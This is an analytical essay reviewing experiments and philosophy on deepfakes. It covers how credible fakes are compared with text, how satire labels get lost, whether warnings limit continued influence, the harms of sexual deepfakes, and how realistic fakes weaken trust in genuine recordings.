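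In three 2023 experiments reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), about 1,050 Americans watched an actor give a lesson on viruses. The words were the same in every version. In one experiment, the researchers laid a ghostly second image over the picture. About 74% of viewers thought someone had digitally altered this version, compared with 14% for the clean one, but average credibility only fell from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. In another experiment, the researchers used a fainter ghost image, an echo on the voice, or sound that lagged a second behind the lips. None of these made the lesson significantly less credible.

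In the remaining experiment, the researchers gave the actor a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Only the combination significantly reduced credibility, from 6.18 to 5.64, although 54% of its viewers said the video had been altered. In the last two experiments, quizzes before and after the lesson showed no significant difference between versions in how much people learned.

The credibility score averages ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the video seemed, so some of the small drop may reflect doubts about the recording rather than the lesson. People also have little reason to reject a neutral lesson from an unknown presenter, and would probably be warier of an accusation of bribery. A quiz measures what people remember, which isn't always what they believe. But the experiments do show that people can take in information from a video they think is artificial.

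### The same story as text, sound and video

In 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether a fake video deceives more people than the same story as audio or text, and reported the results in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025). The 5,724 American participants scrolled through an imitation of a Facebook feed, which for some of them included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination earlier that year. The scandal deceived 42% of people as a deepfake video, 44% as audio and 42% as text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. If realism is what convinces people, the video should have deceived many more of them than the written headline, which has no visual realism.

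The fake's content mattered much more. When the same people later tried to pick out deepfakes from a set of news clips, only 21% identified one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. The clips also differed in quality, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that a fake of the mayor complaining about parking would fool more people than a fake confession, though it would do less damage.

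*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reported that sound and pictures made fabricated speeches easier to catch. When 501 people judged real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, their accuracy was 57% for transcripts, 81% for audio and 86% for video with sound. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 200 people what came to mind, without mentioning fakes. People voiced suspicion of about 32% of the fabricated videos, 13% of the fabricated audio clips and 7% of the fabricated transcripts.

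People have more reason to believe a video than a transcript, but a video also has more details that a faker can get wrong. As fidelity improves, there are fewer such mistakes to notice. When Groh and colleagues used synthetic speech instead of a voice actor, the share of deepfakes that people caught fell from 83% to 72%. Viewers of a flawless video would have to judge it mostly by whether the words sounded plausible, much as readers of a transcript do, and the readers did only slightly better than chance. On these results, greater realism would make fake video about as hard to catch as fake text, which people have long had to deal with.

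Newer experiments disagree about whether video has an advantage:

- Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people invented scandals about an innocent politician. Fake videos did substantial damage to the politician's reputation whether the technique was "cheap" or "deep", while fakes in text alone did not.
- Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, had a first-year student make deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available tools, and found that they were not consistently more effective than text.
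- Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, tested false stories on two topics with 982 Americans. On one of them, the disappearance of flight MH370, text, AI-generated and video versions were equally credible.

The Irish experiment does provide some evidence for the realism claim. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a higher-quality deepfake from a paid service. These percentages are rough because the 443 participants were spread over several versions. The fakes of one of the two politicians also had no effect on voting intentions. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, since a video could hurt a politician's reputation without making people more certain that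 the scandal happened.

Together, these experiments suggest that realism sometimes makes a false story more convincing but isn't necessary for people to believe it. Realism alone also isn't enough to make a fake politically important. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that a deepfake's success as mass manipulation also depends on good timing and on capturing a fragmented audience's attention.

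### Cheapfakes

People often deceive others without using synthetic media. Paris and Donovan, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, coined the term *cheap fakes* in 2019 for manipulations that need no advanced technology, such as cutting footage or changing its speed. That May, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, spread widely after someone slowed it to about three-quarters of normal speed, which made her sound drunk. Weikmann and colleagues mention an interview edited to leave out part of an answer by the British politician Keir Starmer, and a BBC news report that someone recut in 2018, leading people to believe in a nuclear escalation. People have also passed off footage from one war as footage of another.

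Calling all of these low-fidelity fakes is a little misleading. An old war video with a new caption is a faithful recording, and only the caption is false. Viewers can't catch the deception by looking more closely at the picture, so the realism threshold has no bearing on it. This kind of deception was common long before anyone could synthesise a convincing face. Weikmann and colleagues note that genuine material in a false context was the most common type in fact-checks of false images from the war in Ukraine.

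Genuine footage can also make a false soundtrack more convincing. Groh and colleagues played people real speeches and versions in which an actor had replaced the politician's voice. Listeners recognised the actor in about 85% of audio clips, but only about 75% of the time when the real video was included. This may partly explain why *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024) found a cheapfake more credible than a deepfake. Weikmann and colleagues cite that result, and the spliced clip was also more credible in their own experiment.

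People judge a recording partly by where it comes from. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, as cited in *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023), objects that predictions of a deepfake catastrophe assume the public will believe anything that looks real, when people rarely rely on their eyes alone. This is mostly reassuring, but deceivers can also exploit people's trust in a source. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that even a visibly imperfect image can cause a serious mistake if the recipient defers to the sender's apparent authority. A trusted source can also make people doubt real footage. In an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, viewers were more inclined to think a genuine clip was fake after reading the politician's false claim that it was.

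### Satire and Poe's law

Written satire can deceive people without any visual imitation. In 2012, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, repeated an announcement by the American satirical publication *The Onion* that Kim Jong Un was the sexiest man alive. The website added a 55-page photo gallery. The editors evidently didn't realize the source was satirical, despite the story's absurdity.

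In 2005, Nathan Poe wrote on a Christian web forum that some readers would take any parody of a creationist seriously, however extravagant, unless it included a winking smiley or some other obvious sign of humour. People have since applied this remark, known as *Poe's law*, to parodies of any extreme view. Exaggeration shows that something is a parody only when readers know that nobody sincere would go so far, and on the internet they often have reason to think that somebody would.

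Viewers can misunderstand even a prominent frame. In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a liberal comedian who then played a blustering conservative host on Comedy Central. Conservatives found Colbert as funny as liberals did, but they were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. Both groups could see that they were watching comedy, but they disagreed about what Colbert was sincerely asserting, which they could not have settled by inspecting the clip more closely. The signal claim allows for this because it requires viewers to understand the signal as well as receive it.

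### Realistic imitations that do no harm

Many highly realistic imitations also leave nobody worse off. Wax museums make their figures as lifelike as they can, and a visitor who apologises to a wax guard for bumping into it is usually amused a moment later. The film *Forrest Gump* (1994) inserted Tom Hanks into archive footage of President Kennedy and altered Kennedy's mouth to fit new lines. By the plain definition, that is a deepfake made with older tools, but the audience knew they were watching fiction.

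*Trompe l'oeil* painting, whose name means "deceive the eye", does aim to create a false belief. Pliny the Elder tells of a contest in which the Greek painter Zeuxis asked his rival Parrhasius to draw back the curtain and show his picture, then found that the curtain was the picture. Zeuxis was fully deceived for a few seconds, but he lost only the contest. A frame that arrives late can therefore still prevent harm, if it arrives before the deceived person acts on the mistake.

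Political deepfakes can be harmless for similar reasons. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) report in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that only a fraction of those they studied were deceptive. Whether an imitation leaves people with a lasting false belief depends both on how realistic it is and on whether they see the context that shows it is an imitation, which they often don't online.

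### How a clip loses its frame

The satirist's page name and caption aren't part of the video file, so someone who downloads the mayor clip or records it from the screen gets only the pictures and sound. Posting it elsewhere gives it a new frame, such as a stranger's account name and the words "leaked this morning". When a friend passes it on, people's trust in the friend becomes part of the frame too. Later viewers can't tell that the original name and caption are missing.

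The effect could be very large. Suppose 10,000 people watch the video on the satirist's page, and 2% miss the caption and believe the confession. A copy then reaches another 50,000 people, and 40% believe it, roughly the rate for the invented Warren scandal. The number of people deceived rises from 200 to 20,200, even though the video is no more realistic than before.

Copying would also strip the caption from the version with the felt puppet, but viewers could still see that the puppet was made of felt. Signals inside the picture survive copying much better than signals around it. Realism therefore matters indirectly, which is consistent with the signal claim, because the audience of a flawless clip depends entirely on signals that are easy to lose. The satirist could also write "satire" across the picture itself, and copies would keep the label unless somebody cropped it out.

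Visible signals work only if people notice them. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI-generated videos online, says in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) that most viewers can't tell when such a video is fake. According to the article, even gibberish on a street sign will alert a viewer only in the best case.

Removing the frame doesn't always make people believe a fake. Vaccari and Chadwick, writing for the politics site Good Authority, describe an experiment with a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, before the video reveals the trick and explains how deepfakes work. Some participants saw the whole video and others saw versions without the reveal. The cut versions didn't make people more likely to believe that Obama had said the insult, but they did make people more uncertain. The insult was out of character for Obama, which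 may have kept some viewers from believing it even without the reveal. A stranger who knows nothing about the mayor would have less reason to doubt a fake.

### The War of the Worlds broadcast

People can miss a frame even when nobody copies anything. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about an invasion from Mars. Much of it consisted of news bulletins that interrupted dance music to report a landing in New Jersey. An announcer introduced it as a play, but listeners who tuned in late heard no reminder until about 40 minutes into the programme. The next day's newspapers described mass panic.

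The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story scholarly support in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He used polls to estimate that six million people heard the broadcast, 28% of them took it for news, and about 1.2 million felt frightened or disturbed. People who tuned in late were much more likely to take it for news.

Later researchers found that the panic had been greatly exaggerated. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow wrote in *Slate* in 2013 that a ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that night. Only 2% said they were listening to Welles's programme, and none said they were listening to a news broadcast. Cantril's main poll came six weeks later, after extensive press coverage, and he counted listeners who said they had been "disturbed" or "excited" as having panicked. Newspapers also had a motive to make radio look irresponsible, because it was taking their advertising.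 A. Brad Schwartz, who read letters from listeners for *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), found that some people had been terrified but most had understood the programme as fiction.

Everyone heard the same actors and sound effects, so realism doesn't explain why some listeners believed in the invasion when most didn't. Whether they had heard the introduction explains part of the difference. The later research is also a reason to be cautious about stories of mass deception by deepfakes, which can spread just as easily even if no one has counted how many people were fooled.

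Welles imitated the form of a news bulletin, and image generators can now imitate many other forms that people associate with reliable information. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) contains 600 AI-generated images in the style of documents such as official notices, platform screenshots, certificates and receipts, to test whether automated systems can detect them. Someone who wanted to spread the mayor video could use an image generator to add a fake screenshot of a news site reporting the confession. The screenshot would give the audience a false frame, and checking the context would mislead them further unless they went to the news site itself.

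### The White House's altered photograph

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in Minnesota. US Homeland Security secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression. The White House then posted an altered version that showed her crying, with a caption calling her a "far-left agitator". *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that her husband filmed the arrest for more than seven minutes, and that she doesn't appear to cry at any point.

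According to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the image was highly realistic and had no visible watermark or other sign of alteration. People could spot the change only by comparing it with the earlier photograph. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's digital watermarking system initially flagged the image. However, that check helps only people who already suspect the image and know how to run it.

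When critics objected, Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, called the image a meme and wrote that "the memes will continue". The White House had already posted many AI-generated images, often cartoonish ones. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to deflect criticism by presenting it as a joke like those cartoons. Rand thought the purpose of the arrest photograph was "much more ambiguous". Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media team, said that people who are always online would instantly recognise a meme, but grandparents might not, because the picture looks real.

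Even on Henry's defence, the frame reached only part of the audience. The account's reputation for memes suggested a joke, but the rest of the post suggested news, because an official source was using a realistic photograph to announce the real arrest of a named person. Even a viewer who knew about the memes couldn't have told from the picture that the tears were the invented part. Dorr explained this only afterwards, in reply to people who had already found out.

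None of these reports establishes how many people believed that Levy Armstrong had cried, or whether the White House wanted them to. Anyone who believed it was deceived in the broad sense, and also in the strict sense if the White House intended it. Poe's law makes intent harder to settle, because when viewers could take an image as serious or as a joke, whoever posted it can say it was a joke once somebody exposes the alteration. It is easier to assess what viewers could have known when they first saw the post. An obvious cartoon of Levy Armstrong in tears, or a caption admitting to the edit, would have made clear that the scene was invented, though either might still have humiliated her.

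## Harm from fakes that everyone knows are fake

If the satirist's caption works, everyone who watches the mayor's confession knows it never happened, so according to the signal claim it should do little harm. Psychologists have tested a nearly identical case, using a video of a local official confessing to taking a bribe and a warning that the video is a deepfake.

### A fake confession with a warning

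In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, registering their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the first two, 175 and 275 Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official, then watched a minute of what looked like secret footage from a bar, in which Carter admitted taking a bribe. The real version showed an actor, and the deepfake gave him another actor's face. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the confession, so viewers had no basis for judging Carter.

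The third experiment had 223 participants in the UK and involved a less serious offence. Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. The researchers made this deepfake with generative AI trained on a three-minute video of the actor telling an unrelated story.

Before watching the video, some participants read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and an explanation of the term. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint was "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

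| Average guilt rating | Control | Real confession, no warning | Deepfake with warning | Warned viewers who agreed it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, bribe | −0.40 | – | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Experiment 2, bribe | −0.29 | 2.18 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Experiment 3, eating meat | – | 2.00 | 1.04 | 0.67 |

(In the second experiment, the last column includes some people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

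The warning removed a little over 60% of the bribery deepfake's effect in the second experiment. Without the warning, the deepfake produced an average rating of 2.14, almost the same as the real confession and 2.43 points above the control group. Among viewers who read the warning, the difference from the control group fell to 0.91 points. But some of the effect remained even among people who agreed that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people in this group still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in the video. Warned viewers also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

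The evidence against the signal claim is less clear than it looks, even though these viewers appeared to understand the caption and still believe the confession. The group who accepted the warning apparently included people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake, and someone who thinks a confession may be fake can reasonably think that it may also be true. Warned viewers of the bribery video also had to remember where Carter said the money was hidden to stay in the analysis, so the results would have left out anyone who stopped listening because the video was fake.

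The biggest difficulty is that Carter doesn't exist. Clark and Lewandowsky call their design "nested fiction" because a fictional character appears in a fake video within a fictional scenario, and they accept that some participants may have lost track of these layers. Few people would call a film's villain innocent just because the film is fiction. Participants may likewise have treated the video as what Walton calls a prop, one that made it true in the story that Carter took a bribe.

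Clark and Lewandowsky reply that participants' written explanations dealt with the evidence and showed no confusion about the scenario. This is only partly reassuring, because one participant wrote "He admitted that he took the money", which someone could write either after being misled or while playing along with the story.

### Why a correction leaves something behind

Psychologists call the wider pattern the *continued influence effect*. Misinformation often keeps affecting people's judgements even after a clear and credible correction. One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a correction removes part of it without replacing it. For example, someone who learns that an accusation was fake no longer knows who committed the crime. The gap is uncomfortable, so people fill it with whatever information they have, including the accusation.

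Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested this with a crime that had no other suspect. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run in which a fictional local politician, Christian Whittaker, appeared only as someone complaining about the dangerous road. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who said she had seen Whittaker driving the car. Some of these viewers first received a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". A control group saw no video.

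In both experiments the warning made viewers think Whittaker less guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than the control group did. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the effect the video had on viewers who were told the witness was a respected doctor and read no warning.

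The first experiment also compared two accents. The researchers expected British participants to trust a witness with an Indian accent less. Instead, participants thought the British-accented version was more likely to be a deepfake and gave lower guilt ratings after watching it, possibly because flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent. The warning was about equally effective with either accent, so a fake's realism may still affect how much influence it has when it is labelled.

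The scoring in the first experiment probably exaggerated the warning's failure. Spearing and colleagues combined participants' ratings with their written accounts of the crash. An account that didn't mention Whittaker scored −3, while one that mentioned the accusation but doubted it scored 0. People in the control group had no reason to mention him, so a warned viewer who dismissed the accusation in writing could score as more convinced than they did. The second experiment used only ratings and produced the same pattern, so the scoring can't explain the whole effect. But the warning said only that the content was "likely" to be false, so viewers could reasonably keep some suspicion of Whittaker.

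The warning also appeared by itself for at least five seconds. Most labels get less attention than that, so they may have less effect.

If someone knows that the mayor's confession is fake but still concludes that the mayor took a bribe, they have a false belief, and the video has deceived them in the broad sense. Results like these are evidence that disclosure doesn't always prevent deception. They are weaker support for the independent-harm claim, because that claim requires harm without any deception.

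### Thinking less of the politician anyway

An experiment with real politicians comes closer to supporting the independent-harm claim and avoids the problem of fictional characters. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues describe it in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some participants watched a genuine political speech, while others watched a deepfake of a politician saying something out of character. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an extreme anti-immigrant monologue.

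In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that people in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches. Their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell, especially among people who had supported them. Opponents' ratings had little room to fall. The fakes didn't change people's wider political views. Americans who watched the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, though they found her supposed remarks no more believable.

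Watching a politician say something repellent probably leaves a bad impression even on people who doubt that the politician said it. Although average belief in the videos was low, a minority of viewers could have believed them and accounted for most of the damage. But if belief caused all the damage, reducing belief should have reduced the damage too. Petrova reports that a point-by-point fact-check, which some participants read immediately after the videos, lowered belief further without repairing the politicians' reputations.

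Fact-checks have worked better against more plausible fakes. In Dan's experiment with invented scandals, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician's reputation and sometimes eliminated it. This may be because those viewers had believed the scandals and the fact-check changed their minds. Most viewers of the Pelosi deepfake already doubted it, so a fact-check had less to correct.

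The damage to Pelosi and Buma had mostly faded by the end of the week. That is reassuring if a politician faces a single fake in the middle of a term, but less reassuring if the fake appears two days before an election or people see new ones every week.

### Having to deny it

A fake can also do harm by forcing its target to respond. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, begin with a legend about Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. The aide objected that nobody would believe it. Johnson replied that he knew, but wanted to make the man deny it. (The story is almost certainly untrue. In the most plausible version, Johnson was the young aide who objected, and the animal was a sheep.)

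Rini and Cohen imagine the same trick with a deepfake of a politician. Most people realise that the video is probably fake, but comedians joke about it and journalists ask coy questions until the politician has to call a press conference and deny it on live television. Even if everyone accepts the denial, Rini and Cohen think the politician has suffered what they call *illocutionary harm*, in which someone illegitimately forces a person to make a statement. They compare it with the self-criticisms that Chinese citizens had to write under Mao. In their view, it takes away people's control over what they say and when, which is an injury beyond distress or a damaged reputation.

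A fake can do this even when its content is true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, before de Rossi had said publicly that she was gay. She was able to avoid the subject for several years. Rini and Cohen argue that if someone had made a deepfake of her coming out, she would have had to denounce it and then either confirm or deny that she was gay.

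These examples don't quite meet the condition that everybody knows the video is fake. If nobody had any doubt, a denial would serve little purpose, and de Rossi would have had to respond because news organisations might have taken the video as genuine. The examples do show that a fake can cause harm without persuading many people, since a few people who are unsure, or a few reporters pretending to be, may be enough to force a response. The captioned video of the mayor could force one too if the local paper asked whether there was any truth in it.

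Another of Rini and Cohen's examples, which they call *panoptic gaslighting*, involves deception more directly. An abuser shows a victim a long series of slightly altered videos of the victim's own life, until the victim no longer trusts their memory. The harm is grave, but it depends on the victim being unable to tell what is false.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest cases of harm without deception. The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who in 2017 posted videos with famous actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. According to Rini and Cohen, other users asked for particular actresses in particular sex acts, and some wanted videos of former girlfriends or acquaintances. People who order a fake know that it is fake. Reddit closed the forum under its policy against "involuntary pornography".

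A 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace, cited by Benn (2025) in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, notes that a growing body of scholarship holds that the main harm of sexualized deepfakes comes from making and circulating sexual images without consent, rather than from deceiving viewers. Some lawmakers have made the same distinction. Virginia, for example, banned deepfakes in "revenge porn" in 2019.

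The harm can be severe. After a sexual deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread in 2018, strangers sent her messages asking what she charged for sex, and she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. She has said she censored herself afterwards. Some of her harassers may have believed the video, but their messages were abusive either way, and a caption saying "fake" might not have stopped any of them.

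Philosophers have explained in several ways what is wrong with these videos apart from their consequences. Rini and Cohen call it *virtual domination*, because the maker takes a specific woman's likeness and has it do whatever the maker wants. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) judges a deepfake by whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. De Ruiter considers deepfakes suspect but not inherently wrong, and says their most distinctive wrong is using people's faces or voices to portray them in ways they would not agree to. Labeling a deepfake can keep viewers from being misled, but it doesn't make the portrayal any more acceptable to the person shown.

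Benn argues that sexual images require separate consent. Agreeing to have sex isn't agreeing to be filmed, so a hidden camera in a holiday rental wrongs the guests it records having sex. On Benn's account, the maker of a sexual deepfake wrongs the person depicted by using their likeness or photograph for pornography without permission. Privacy alone can't explain the objection, because the deepfake may be made from a public holiday photograph that reveals nothing intimate, and the sexual scene is invented.

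### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020, the philosopher Carl Öhman made the question harder with an example that *Deepfakes at Face Value* describes. B uses ordinary pictures that A has posted of herself online to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that A will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the video or learn of it. Nobody is deceived, and A's reputation, career and feelings don't suffer. Öhman expects most people to say that B has still done something wrong. Yet most people don't condemn private sexual fantasies, and it is difficult to say how B's video differs from one. Öhman calls this the *pervert's dilemma*.

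Öhman answers that B's act looks harmless only in isolation. Sexual deepfakes are part of a larger system in which men make and consume images that reduce women to sexual objects, and he thinks a private video gets its ethical significance from that system. *Deepfakes at Face Value* accepts that this helps explain why the practice is so bad for women, but objects that the same secret video would also wrong a rich, straight, white Western man. If so, gender inequality can't be the whole explanation.

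The paper proposes instead that people have an interest in authority over what others do with their image, whether or not a particular use harms them. It compares a deepfake to a forged cheque. If A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount, A loses only what A owed. B has still wronged A, because the decision to pay was A's to make. Similarly, a frame-by-frame deepfake of a scene that a pornographic actor really performed shows nothing that the actor didn't do, but whoever makes it still wrongs the actor.

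The comparison explains how an act could be wrong without harm or falsehood, but it assumes that people control their likeness roughly as they control a bank account. Anyone who thinks B's video is just an elaborate fantasy will reject that assumption. *Deepfakes at Face Value* concedes that intuitions about the sealed video are at a stalemate, and quotes two philosophers who doubt that making such a video and keeping it strictly to oneself is inherently wrong.

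*"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (Young, 2026) examines the same boundary through an episode of *Star Trek*. An engineer called Barclay uses the Holodeck, a room that generates lifelike characters, to create versions of his colleagues, including a sexualised one of the ship's counsellor. Young argues that this differs from imagining a colleague because Barclay's fantasy now exists outside his head, where it responds to him and he can manipulate it. This distinguishes B's video from a daydream, although somebody could still ask why the difference should matter if nobody ever finds out.

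The independent-harm claim holds however that question is settled. Sexual deepfakes can leak, and many of their makers want to share them. Once one circulates, the person shown can be humiliated and harassed by people who know it is fake, so telling viewers that it is fake doesn't remove the injury.

### Would a crude drawing wrong someone less?

Fidelity seems to matter even when a fake deceives no one. Most people would probably rather be the subject of a crude sexual drawing than of a photorealistic sexual video. The accounts give different reasons for this.

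Benn distinguishes two ways in which an image can be "of" someone. It can look enough like them to be recognisable, and it can have a material connection to them, as a photograph does. Photographs give people a sense of closeness to their subject that handmade pictures don't. A deepfake made from someone's photographs has the material connection even if its maker alters the face beyond recognition. A drawing from imagination has no such connection, but on Benn's account a recognisable pornographic drawing would still require consent. It is hard to see how a drawing wrongs someone if it doesn't name them and is too crude for anybody to recognise them.

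*Deepfakes at Face Value* distinguishes deepfakes from drawings by how they are made: an artist interprets the person they draw, while someone who makes a deepfake uses data about the person's face and voice to generate a performance. On this view, a flickering face swap is the same kind of wrong as a flawless one, and an extremely realistic pencil drawing is not. That seems doubtful. The method may add a wrong, but the appearance matters too. Someone who saw two indistinguishable sexual pictures of themselves would surely object to both, and would be unlikely to feel much better on learning that an artist had spent weeks on one of them.

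Rini and Cohen argue that greater realism puts more pressure on the victim to respond. An impostor's text message is easier to ignore than a video message, and a faked live call would be even harder to ignore. Young observes that even an inaccurate simulation exploits a real person's identity, and that a convincing one may give a stronger impression of dealing with that person. But Young considers interaction more important than realism, because a user can question, insult or rewrite a responsive character in ways that are impossible with even a sharp photograph.

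Realism also makes it more dangerous for a fake to lose its label, since a sexual deepfake may later reach an employer who does not know it is fake. Some of the extra harm from realism is therefore a risk of future deception, and the rest comes from how vividly the image shows a recognisable person.

A crude drawing usually wrongs the person it depicts less than a realistic fake does, but not always. A stick figure labelled with a pupil's name and passed around a classroom could do more damage than a polished deepfake that its maker deletes. Nothing suggests that the wrong changes suddenly when a fake becomes realistic enough to deceive. Viewers who can see the join between a woman's face and a stranger's body can still use the image to degrade her, and removing the join makes an existing wrong worse.

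### Ridicule without consent

Cartoonists and impressionists also use people's likenesses without permission, often in ways their subjects hate. The mayor would probably object to all four versions of the confession, including the felt puppet. If portraying people against their will is always wrong, so is most political satire, and politicians could veto any joke about themselves.

Synthetic media has become part of this tradition. Wack and colleagues found that some political deepfakes mock politicians through absurd humour, while others promote a cause or try to make a candidate look good. Rini and Cohen describe a 2018 deepfake from a Flemish socialist party, in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The mouth didn't match the rest of the face, and the fake Trump ended by saying that climate change was fake, "just like this video". Some commenters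 apparently missed the joke, but using Trump's face without his consent doesn't seem to have seriously wronged him.

Benn's account handles this example most easily because it bases its demand for consent on the special status of sexual images. Young explicitly allows for depiction, fiction and impersonation, and proposes a presumption against unauthorised interactive simulations rather than a complete ban. *Deepfakes at Face Value* distinguishes drawing from simulation, which would protect the cartoonist but makes the satirist's synthetic video suspect even when the puppet speaks the same lines. It would be strange if changing the tool turned an acceptable joke into a wrong. A defender could reply that the mayor has a claim over the use of their face, but that the public's interest in mocking officials outweighs it.

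That reply works best when the joke is about how an official uses power. A sexual deepfake of the mayor would still be unacceptable, because it would not be a comment on how the mayor governs. The reply also doesn't justify mockery by the powerful. The White House altered the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest to show her crying. This was a government using a citizen's likeness to humiliate her, and labelling the image as altered would not have changed that.

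Satire is also meant to harm its targets. If the captioned video makes voters laugh at a mayor who really hands contracts to friends, the mayor loses support but has no obvious grievance. The complaint is much stronger if the mayor is honest and the video leaves voters with a vague suspicion of bribery, as Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest it might. Exaggerating something the mayor really did is less likely to create a false suspicion than inventing a crime, because viewers who discount the joke will still remember something true.

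## What realistic fakes do to trust in real recordings

Suppose the mayor really takes a bribe, a waiter films it on a phone, and the mayor says the video is a deepfake. The denial is more plausible than it would have been twenty years ago, because most people now know that software can make such a video. This harms people who need others to believe a genuine recording. The harm depends on how realistic fakes are in general, not on any particular fake.

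### How much a video proves

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, sets out Fallis's analogy with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. Where only coral snakes live, the colouring is strong evidence that a snake is venomous. Where king snakes live too, the same colouring is weaker evidence, even when the snake is a coral snake.

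A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence like this:

P(video | event) / P(video | no event)

The top line is the chance that such a video would appear if the event had happened, and the bottom line is the chance that it would appear if the event had not happened. By Bayes' rule, a viewer who has seen the video should multiply the odds they gave the event beforehand by this ratio to get their new odds.

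Say a voter starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the mayor takes bribes, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the ratio is 900, the odds after watching the waiter's video are 100 to 1, so the voter should be 99% confident. If the ratio is only 9, the odds are even and the voter should be 50% confident, even though the video is just as genuine.

Such numbers could arise among 1,000 hypothetical mayors, of whom 100 take bribes and 9 are filmed doing so. When faking is difficult, perhaps one honest mayor in 10,000 appears in a convincing fake, so there is about one fake for every hundred real videos. If faking becomes easy and the rate rises to one in 100, the 900 honest mayors will appear in 9 fakes, as many as there are real videos. The cost of faking therefore matters, and according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust video partly because it has been so expensive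 and slow to fake.

The realism of fakes matters because viewers can discount the ones they spot. Viewers with the detection rates from the DF26 experiment would accept 76% of real videos and about 47% of fakes as real. If the waiter's video looked real to them, they could raise their confidence that it was genuine from 50% to about 62%. At the realism threshold, looking closely would leave their confidence at 50%.

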